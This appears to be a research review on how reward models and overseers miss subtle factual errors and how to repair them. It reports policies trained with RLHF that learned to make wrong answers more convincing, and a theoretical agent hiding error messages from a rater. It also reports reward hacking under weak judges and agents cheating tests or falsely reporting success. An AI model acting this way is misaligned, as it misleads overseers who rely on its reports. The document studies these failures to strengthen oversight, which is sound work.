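### Wrong answers that became more convincing

These experiments measured true accuracy, but not whether people could still spot the mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this in two tasks. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one, a model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Thirty-five reviewers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was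 right. In the other, a model wrote Python programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was simply whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. These are the shares of wrong answers that reviewers accepted as correct:

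| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The comparison covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. The wrong answers had become less conspicuous, and reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the policy's answers overall, although its accuracy barely improved.

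Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all of the reviewer's tests. They also had more tangled logic and fewer of the out-of-range errors that reviewers looked for first. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The original policy's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, and its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly organised.

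Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

Other researchers later inspected the code and argued that the set-up made this outcome likely. In the question task, neither reward model received the passage, so the score couldn't depend on whether the passage supported the answer. The original paper's appendix doesn't include the passage in its list of the reward models' inputs. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 89 per cent of cases this wasn't enough to answer the question. The policy could therefore learn to be persuasive but had little chance to learn to be right. The code also cut off roughly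 a third of the programming problems.

The critics reran the question task with the more general of the two kinds of reward model. They used a newer language model, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward increased. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, so it's unknown whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

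Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They said truncation is common in popular training software and that they had never prompted, trained or rewarded the policy to deceive people.

The critique makes it hard to treat the increases in the question task as typical of RLHF, but it doesn't undermine the measurements of human reviewers. The two sets of results are also compatible, since training made wrong arguments more convincing when the reward could reflect only how an argument read, and made answers more accurate when the reward model could check the passage. *ContextRL* (2026) supports the idea that the reward model's access to information matters, since its reward models identified more of the wrongly accepted answers when they had more reference material. The critique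 applies less to the programming result, because a reward based on two easy tests would miss many errors even if the policy saw every problem in full.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what to expect in theory when raters lack information. In their model, a policy produces a sequence of events *s* with true value *G*(*s*). The rater observes only part of it, forms a belief about the rest and judges the value to be *G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*). The rater can be wrong in two directions:

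$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big) \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

*E*<sup>+</sup> is how much the rater overestimates the result, and *E*<sup>−</sup> is how much the rater underestimates it. Ordinary RLHF learns *G*<sub>obs</sub> and so favours the policy that looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better and raters overestimate it more. Overjustification means that raters underestimate the policy less but it is actually worse, because it gives up something of value to make a good impression.

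In their example of deceptive inflation, an AI agent installs software while the rater reads a log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing nothing is worth 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because the user has to discover it later. If the log shows no error, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks a hidden failure has probability *p* values such a log at −5*p*, so hiding the error looks better than showing it whenever *p* is below 0.8, even though hiding it is always worse.

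More suspicious raters remove this incentive but can create the opposite one. If they assume that an agent that reports nothing has skipped the job, the agent does better by printing a long, unwanted log. In small simulations, the agent switched behaviour at the predicted level of suspicion in every case of the first example and all but four cases of the second.

A subtle factual error fits this theory because it is part of the answer that the rater in effect doesn't observe. Padding also fits if it reassures a doubtful rater but makes the answer worse for the reader. But the proof assumes unlimited comparisons, raters whose choices follow a Bradley–Terry rule given their beliefs, and observations that depend in a fixed way on what happened. It also concerns the optimal policy for the learned reward, which real training may never reach, and it doesn't predict how large either fault will be.

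### What later training experiments found

Later experiments mostly used language models instead of people to check the trained policy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of answers got the top rating from the evaluator. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the policy used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false.

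In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked reward errors while training policies on medical and science questions, with either a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) judging whether each answer met a rubric's criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and measured the share that three frontier models all judged unmet. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

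The weak judge's mistakes accounted for a growing share of the policy's gains, but the types of mistake hardly changed. Throughout training, for example, the judge often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. If training steadily favoured the least detectable errors, we might expect the mix of mistakes to shift. However, these categories describe why the judge was wrong, not how easily a person would notice the error.

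Even with the strong judge, the trained model's answers became more complete but less factually correct, and judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model overall. A rubric that mostly rewards including certain points does little to penalize adding false ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how edits changed a rubric-based reward before any training. Deleting the key recommendation from a medical answer lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase used as a control. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

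Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the kind of rubric it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. A language model, not a clinician, did the scoring. The damage depended on the subject, and in creative writing two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

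### The argument about automated research

Some researchers hope to use AI agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents would also help assess whether the next, more capable system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage them.

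The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. Training agents on human approval of such work favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Later experience exposes such mistakes in most fields, but in AI safety research they might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

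Bowkis and colleagues give evidence that current agents make serious mistakes. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, and they have no experiment showing that optimisation makes errors in research harder to find. The closest evidence is the human study by Wen and colleagues, which used short tasks and, for the question-answering tasks, a reward model that couldn't check the answer.

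The filtering example supports a limited version of the claim. Selection alone cut the share of errors that an equally capable reviewer would catch from 55 to 22 per cent. It also reduced the total number of errors, so the work becomes less reliable only if the remaining errors are serious or point in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues think they may well point in the same direction, because agents with the same weights and training data can share a mistaken assumption. Ten papers that all depend on that assumption would look like ten pieces of evidence for safety but provide little more than one.

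### Why the effect may be smaller

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checks and their mistakes. At least 99 per cent of the answers that rule-based mathematical checkers accept are correct. These checkers also reject many correct answers because of notation or formatting, but this mostly slows learning. Checking only the final answer still leaves errors in the explanation unpunished.

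Tests for programs are easier to pass with wrong code. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on held-out problems. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps, so the policy apparently never learned to look for gaps in the tests. The policy trained on only two easy tests did get better at passing reviewers' tests with wrong programs, perhaps because its reward had much larger gaps.

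Many subtle errors may also be too varied to reinforce. A wrong date in one answer and a wrong enzyme in another share no obvious feature that a policy could learn to repeat. If the reward misses both, its mistakes act more like random noise. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions still reached 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 per cent without the flips. But a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the review's 46 policy-training studies used a Qwen model.

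Another hope is that honest habits learned where the reward can detect mistakes will carry over to where it can't. A policy that checks its facts in both cases would make fewer subtle errors before any selection takes place. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this on tasks nobody can judge. Most factual errors are easier to study, because an expert with enough time can find them even if the reward model and ordinary raters don't. Developers could therefore train on facts the reward model can check and have experts examine the policy's answers about other facts.

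Developers can use the same kind of expert review to tell whether training is spreading subtle errors or merely failing to remove them. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's mistakes on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, because a fixed test set doesn't show how those mistakes change. Experts can also count the subtle errors per hundred clean answers at both points. If the reward ignores subtle errors, this ratio should stay roughly level even as their share of all errors rises. If the ratio goes up, the policy has probably learned to make errors that earn more reward than correct answers do.

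## Making a reward model more sensitive to factual errors

The right fix for a reward model that misses subtle errors depends on why it misses them. The model may reward polish too much, or its training data may have included too few pairs of answers that differ by one fact. It may also lack the relevant facts, apply a vague standard, or have learned from raters who missed the errors. Many published fixes target style or general quality, so a better benchmark score afterwards doesn't always mean the model penalizes factual errors more.

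### Removing the bonus for style

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM with an example in which the method corrects a reward model's ranking of two answers. Without CIRM, the reward model FsfairX gave −3.0468 to a short, correct explanation of why leaves change colour in autumn and −3.0312 to a long, formatted one that credits an invented "autumn hormone". With CIRM, the correct explanation scored −3.0625 and the wrong one −3.1250.

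CIRM adjusts the reward model as it scores answers, so the model needs no retraining. The researchers ran 500 preference pairs through the reward model and looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the prompt. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM fixes those neurons at their median values. This affected 1.7 per cent of the neurons in a small model called GRM and under 0.1 per cent in FsfairX.

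The researchers also tested an older correction, which estimates how scores change with length and subtracts that effect. These are the accuracies on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and wrong answers in different styles:

| Reward model and correction | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
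| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length correction | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |

The "same style" column best shows how well the models detect errors, and it hardly changes. The length correction raised FsfairX's accuracy by 30 percentage points when the wrong answer had the richer style, but lowered it by 29 points when the correct answer did. The correction replaced a preference for richly styled answers with a preference for plain ones, so the gain in the last column doesn't mean that FsfairX became much better at spotting errors.

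The invented reward model from the earlier worked example deducts 0.2 points for a subtle error, with noise of 0.4, and adds 0.1 for each sentence of padding. If the wrong answer has three sentences of padding, the correct answer scores higher only 40 per cent of the time. Removing the padding bonus raises this to 69 per cent. But the model still deducts 0.2 points for the error and *d′* is still 0.5, so it is no better at detecting the error.

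Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove style bonuses in a way that makes the same point mathematically. They record a reward model's internal activations at the end of verbose correct answers and of concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p* that represents verbosity. They then subtract the part of each answer's activations *h* that lies along this direction:

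$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the activations, *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*h*. If δ is the original answer's activations minus the mutant's, the score drop before the repair is *w*<sup>⊤</sup>δ. Afterwards it is

$$w^{\top}\delta - (w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}\delta)$$

The second term is zero if the error doesn't move the activations along the verbosity direction. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" doesn't make an answer wordier, so the penalty should stay about the same.

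The results fit this prediction. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with either a concise or a verbose correct one. The four newer models penalised verbosity, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for long answers. The repair raised one of these models' accuracy from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent when the correct answer was verbose. When the correct answer was concise, the accuracy of all four changed by less than one percentage point.

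The fifth model, an older one based on DeBERTa, had the opposite bias. It chose the correct answer 83.7 per cent of the time when that answer was verbose, but only 49.5 per cent when it was concise. After the repair, the figures were 46.6 and 45.8 per cent. The high accuracy had come from the model's preference for longer answers, and without that preference it did no better than chance.

Removing a bonus for sounding confident may help more. When the same researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers, correct answers beat wrong ones less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. They then removed the direction that represents hedging. Before the removal, on one set of factual questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B preferred the direct wording of a correct answer 95 per cent of the time when it ranked the answers correctly, and 79 per cent of the time when it didn't.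 Afterwards, these figures were 72 and 32 per cent. The preference for confident wording now depended much more on whether the model ranked the answers correctly, although the change gave it no new factual information.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, even on questions they got right without the suggestion. Removing one direction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

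Both methods need only a few hundred examples and no retraining. Removing the verbosity direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. But the gains in correctness are also small. When Fein and colleagues used the modified models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Shinoda and colleagues used theirs to label preference data to train two language models. The trained models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, changed by −0.3 to +1.0 points.

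### Training on pairs that differ by one error

Inserting errors into good answers creates pairs of near-identical answers, which ordinary preference data mostly lack. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test, though it trains the policy directly, without a reward model.

In this method, a language model rewrites good answers to include a factual or calculation mistake, a flaw in logic or an invented detail. Training then makes the original answers more likely and the altered ones less likely. The researchers compared this with the same training on ordinary preference data, where the worse answers came from various language models. These are the results for two of the four models they trained:

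| Model and training | TruthfulQA | School mathematics | Reasoning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 42.4 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary pairs | 51.0 | 73.4 | 59.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, planted errors | 60.2 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama3-8B, before | 36.2 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama3-8B, ordinary pairs | 38.9 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B, planted errors | 55.0 | 72.2 | 62.9 | 64.7 |

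The gains on TruthfulQA were large, but general knowledge didn't improve, so the training probably taught the models to use what they already knew rather than teaching them new facts. The Llama model also got worse at mathematics and reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, gained only one point on TruthfulQA.

Much of the gain didn't depend on choosing the types of error. When Rao and colleagues asked for errors without naming a type, the Qwen 7B model still reached 55.6 on TruthfulQA. The score also depended on how wrong the altered answers were. It was 49.8 when they contained a few errors, 55.6 when they contained many, and only 45.7 when they were almost entirely wrong. So the smallest alterations, which are the most like subtle errors, weren't the most useful. The model that plants the errors also has to be capable enough. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score reached only 44.8.

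The altered answers with invented details were also often noticeably shorter than the originals, so a reward model could learn to penalize short answers instead of false ones. As in testing, the generator that introduces the errors should also make a harmless edit to the correct answer.

Planted errors also don't tell the reward model how much each error matters. If every pair simply labels the original as better, a wrong date gets the same training signal as a dangerous dose. One solution is to replace the label with a target probability *q* that the original should win, based on experts' severity ratings. For a score gap Δ, the loss becomes

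$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[q\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The best gap depends on *q* in the same way it earlier depended on the share of labellers. A target of 0.95 for the dangerous dose gives a gap of 2.94 points, and a target of 0.6 for the wrong date gives 0.41. Control edits get a target of 0.5, which trains the model to score the original and edited answers equally. Rao and colleagues didn't test this method, which would need experts to rate many errors.

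### Giving the scorer the facts

Training on pairs can't teach a reward model every fact it might need. Giving it a reference answer can help a lot. In the FBI benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo never gave full marks to an answer with a reversed fact when it also had the original answer. Most questions don't come with a reference answer, though, so developers often use search results, which can be wrong or misleading.

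*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that dates the writing of George Orwell's *1984* to 1949. A document that correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication seems to support this, but according to the paper, Orwell wrote the book in 1948. For each sentence, the paper's reward model therefore first assesses whether the documents support it, then writes brief reasoning and assesses whether it is true.

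To train the model, annotators labelled 93,322 sentences from answers to questions that people had typed into a Chinese search engine. One annotator judged whether the documents supported each sentence. Another checked whether the sentence was true, using outside sources where necessary, and explained why. Training took about 28 hours on 128 graphics processors.

About 12 per cent of the test sentences were wrong. The F1 score measures how well a model found them by combining the share of wrong sentences it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. A process reward model trained on the correctness labels alone scored 0.319, and the new model scored 0.345. Flagging every sentence would score 0.217.

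The other published scores make it possible to work out hit and false-alarm rates, and these make the improvement look much smaller:

| Reward model | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 25.6% | 4.8% | 1.01 |
| New model without written reasoning | 25.4% | 4.3% | 1.05 |
| New model with written reasoning | 28.8% | 5.7% | 1.02 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 29.7% | 5.9% | 1.03 |

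The final model flagged more wrong sentences but also more correct ones, and *d′* hardly changed, so training seems to have lowered the criterion rather than improved detection. The *d′* values assume equal spreads, however, so they could hide a small improvement. The reinforcement learning stage gave an extra reward for flagging wrong sentences, which would tend to lower the criterion. The final model still missed about 70 per cent of the wrong sentences.

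Even so, the reward was useful in training. Ma and colleagues trained a policy with their reward model, with a separate preference model that rewarded usefulness, or with both. GPT-4.1 then counted the answers in which every sentence was correct:

| Reward used in training | 94 difficult search questions | 100 questions from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48 | 66 |
| Preference model | 53 | 76 |
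| New reward model | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

On the difficult questions, the new reward model alone added only two fully correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. The combination did best on both sets, so rewarding usefulness didn't make answers less correct here.

Other factuality rewards split an answer into claims and check each one against search results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more factual, but could not fully reproduce any of them. None of the five substantially improved factual accuracy when applied to the same 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained each method only once and with smaller budgets than the original papers, so more training might still produce larger gains.

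One of the methods, FactGRPO, shows how counting claims can go wrong. If an answer makes *T* claims and the search results support *S* of them, the main part of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

An answer with ten supported claims and two false ones scores 10/13, or 0.77. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 20/23, or 0.87, without correcting either mistake. The formula also penalizes each mistake less in a longer answer. Turning one supported claim into a false one lowers the score by 0.09 if the answer makes ten claims but by only 0.02 if it makes forty, and the penalty is the same whether the claim is a date or a drug dose.

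The full reward also includes a relevance score from a judge, but that score was too weak to prevent this. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of the biographies that the FactGRPO policy wrote, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. They describe this as reward hacking. However, the policies from the other methods that wrote long answers included irrelevant claims at least as often, in up to 46 per cent of biographies. The average reward hardly rose during training, which used about a tenth of the original number of steps. The study therefore doesn't show that training made irrelevant claims more common.

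Two other methods had clearer problems. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A policy that is right with probability *p* earns an average of 3*p* − 1 points by answering, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. On 500 difficult questions, the released KnowRL model declined 93 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the model it started from. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. With FAITH, the average length of the model's biographies fell from 274 words to three. The researchers attribute this mainly to the short answers in its supervised training data.

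The automatic checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, the checker was correct for 97 per cent of those it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. A policy trained with such a checker may learn to leave out true facts that are hard to find online.

### Making vague standards specific

A judge sometimes misses an error it could recognise because the rubric lacks a clear instruction to check for it. *Mubric* uses planted errors to look for such gaps. For each task, language models write a rubric and a reference answer, then plant errors in copies of the answer. A judge scores all the versions. If an error lowers the overall score by less than 8 points out of 100 and the score on every rubric item by less than 2 points out of 4, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if it increases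 the penalties for the planted errors.

In one example, the task was to estimate how many words people speak each day. The altered answer gave 130 × 60 as 78,000. The rubric already required consistent arithmetic with no major errors, yet the judge gave the answer full marks, even when it rescored the answer three times. The revised rubric required the judge to check that each intermediate calculation followed from the assumptions. With this more specific instruction, the judge caught the error and gave the altered answer 0 out of 4 on that item, which lowered its total from 100 to 82.35.

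In another example, a recipe for tahini falsely claimed that toasting sesame seeds removes all their natural oils. The rubric covered ingredients and steps but not factual accuracy, so the recipe scored 100. The revised rubric added an item on accuracy, and the score fell to 87.5. Adding such an item works only when the judge knows enough to recognise the false claim.

The researchers tested the method on 703 pairs of answers. It gave the better answer the higher score 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for the best existing method. With one of the two judges, they also measured how much the planted errors helped. Accuracy was 47.9 per cent with the first version of the rubric and 51.8 per cent after the revisions. Asking a model to improve the rubric without showing it any missed errors reduced accuracy to 45.4 per cent.

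The most relevant pairs for factual errors are the 129 chat questions from RM-Bench. The revisions raised accuracy on these from 39.5 to 42.6 per cent, or by four questions. This is little evidence yet that the method makes this judge better at detecting factual errors. The method also retests each revised rubric on the same errors that led to the revision. Testing on new errors, along with control edits, would show whether the rubric has improved more generally or the judge has just become stricter.

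Standards can also change during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers every five training steps and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A judge then checks every new answer against the list, and each penalty that applies takes 0.5 points off the reward. The system drops penalties that no longer apply to any answers.

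The researchers tested the penalties on mental health counselling and creative writing. Without the penalties, the policy's reward kept rising while its quality, as rated by a language model, eventually fell. About 60 per cent of its counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". With the penalties, the counselling score near the end of training was 3.84 out of 6 instead of 3.39, and the writing score was 60.8 out of 100 instead of 56.0. The method requires an extra check by a judge on every answer.

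Almost all the penalties were for padding, phrasing or structure, and none in counselling was for a false fact. This is partly because the system adds a penalty only for a pattern that appears in answers to at least two different prompts, so it would overlook a wrong date in one answer and a wrong dose in another. The judge also sees only the conversation, with no sources to check.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 new pairs in which the worse answer showed one of the bad habits. The policy then learned mostly different habits that raised its reward, and quality fell again. Training on pairs with planted factual errors might fail in the same way if the pairs cover only a few kinds of error.

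### Helping raters find errors

None of these fixes corrects preference labels from people who missed the errors. One way to improve the labels is to show raters a critique of each answer before they choose. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, then trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques pointing out such bugs.

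The trained critic caught more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. On code with ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The second result measures preference rather than detection, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much harder the natural bugs were to find. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, which is direct evidence that such ratings miss errors.

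However, the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

False alarms can greatly reduce the benefit of critiques. In the simple model of raters from earlier, critiques that raise the share who notice an error from 10 to 60 per cent raise the penalty from 0.18 to 1.21 points. If critiques also convince another 20 per cent of raters that the correct answer contains an error, and 95 per cent of those choose the wrong answer, the penalty is only 0.75 points. The false alarms then cancel nearly half of the improvement.

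In later systems, the reward model writes the critique itself. Ma and colleagues' model, for example, writes its reasoning before deciding whether a sentence is true. In their results, this led the model to flag more of the wrong sentences but also more of the correct ones. Developers who give critiques to raters should therefore include correct answers and control edits, and measure how often the critiques lead raters to reject them.

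### Testing a repaired reward model

A test of any repair should compare the original and repaired reward models on errors that weren't used in the repair. The test needs new kinds of error as well as new examples, because the repaired model may have learned to recognise a particular kind of edit. If the repair used altered numbers and swapped names, the test should include negations and missing caveats. Some of the test errors should come from a different generator, and some should concern subjects the repair didn't cover.

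The test also needs control edits that introduce no errors, because a repair can make the model more sensitive to every change without making it better at detecting errors. Testers should report both *d′* and the average drop in reward for errors of equal severity, since a repair may improve only one of them. They should also include some pairs that match in style and some that differ, because a style repair can greatly improve results on the pairs that differ without changing how well the model detects errors.

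The next step is to repeat the test with errors that language models made on their own. Experts can find these errors in ordinary answers and correct each answer with as few changes as possible. If the repair to the reward model increases its penalty for planted errors but not for natural ones, it has probably learned something about how the planted errors were made.

Finally, testers should train two policies from the same starting point, one with the original reward model and one with the repaired one, and have experts fact-check both policies' answers. If the repair cut the share of answers with a subtle error from 20 to 15 per cent, testers would need about 900 answers from each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

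The experts should also count refusals and relevant correct claims, since a policy can make fewer errors by saying less. It's best to test the policies at several points during training. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the score of the policy without penalties peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the final step, so a single test at the peak would have missed the decline.

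## Using planted errors to check an overseer of capable systems

Experts can fact-check enough answers to compare two policies, but they can't check everything a capable AI system writes after deployment. Organisations therefore rely on an overseer, a person or model that reviews the work and flags what looks wrong. If the overseer flags three errors in a thousand answers, the answers may be very good or the overseer may be missing most of the errors, and nobody can tell which without a list of the errors. Auditors can estimate the share of errors the overseer misses by planting some among the ordinary work and counting how many it catches.

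### Running the audit

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning to test twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. The errors were general, mathematical, numerical or citation errors, and each type came at three levels that the researchers called subtle, clear and blatant. They spread each paper's errors over three copies, with at most four in each, and added a copy with no planted errors to count false alarms. A flag in that copy could be a real error in the original paper, so other models checked these flags, with help from software for numbers and equations.

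The best systems found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning. But an error's label didn't always match how hard it was to find. A typo counted as a subtle general error, and a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results as a clear one. In astrophysics, the ten systems that found more than a handful of errors caught 53.5 per cent of the subtle general errors and only 41.0 per cent of the clear ones. Auditors should therefore have readers measure how conspicuous each error is, as they would for any set of mutants.

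Researchers who plant errors also need to verify that they are real errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues had one model plant errors in papers from eight fields and another filter out edits that weren't real errors. When the researchers checked 40 of the remaining edits by hand, 33 were valid errors, two weren't errors and five were ambiguous. Clumsy wording could also give a planted error away. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged that 34 per cent of a sample of 50 planted contradictions didn't fit with the sentences around them.

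The overseer should work under its usual conditions and not know which items contain planted errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in conference papers and kept the evidence against them in each paper. Two open-weight models found 12.1 per cent of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2 per cent when also told to cross-check numbers and figures. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, longer instructions raised the detection rate of Claude Code, a general coding agent, from 29 to 61 per cent with the same model and tools. If an audit gives the overseer more careful instructions than it gets in everyday work, the overseer will look better than it is.

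The rate of planted errors should be realistic too, because people need more evidence to report an error when errors are rare. Audits are slow when the rate is low. At two planted errors per hundred items, an audit needs 5,000 items to include 100 errors. Auditors also have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before anyone relies on the work.

Running a model several times on the same planted errors doesn't make up for having few errors. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in 24 models that predict patients' outcomes. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always agreed, so the test amounted to 24 observations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate was 80 to 99 per cent. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of its kind.

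### Why one detection rate isn't enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of conspicuous errors and 10 per cent of subtle ones. If 80 of 100 planted errors are conspicuous, the reviewer catches 66 per cent overall. If only 20 are conspicuous, the reviewer catches 24 per cent. The overall rate therefore depends on which errors the auditors plant, so they should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately, along with false alarms on correct work.

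To find out what a detection rate means for the people who use the work, auditors can use an identity from *Auditing the Judge* (2026). If a share π of all items is wrong, the overseer catches a share *R* of the wrong ones and holds back a share *b* of all items, then the share of wrong items among those released is

$$\pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

Suppose 10 per cent of items are wrong, half of them conspicuously, and A also holds back 5 per cent of the correct items. A then catches 45 per cent of the errors and holds back 9 per cent of all items, so 6.0 per cent of the released items are wrong. Now suppose 10 per cent of items are still wrong, but all of them subtly, because training has already removed the conspicuous errors. A is as good a reviewer as before but catches only 10 per cent of these errors, so review lowers the share of wrong items only from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

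### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

There is an older method that needs no planted errors. The mathematician George Pólya described it in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Two people read the same text independently. The first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists. The first reader therefore found a share *c*/*b* of the second reader's errors. If the first reader found the same share of all the errors, the total is

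$$\hat{N} = \frac{ab}{c}$$

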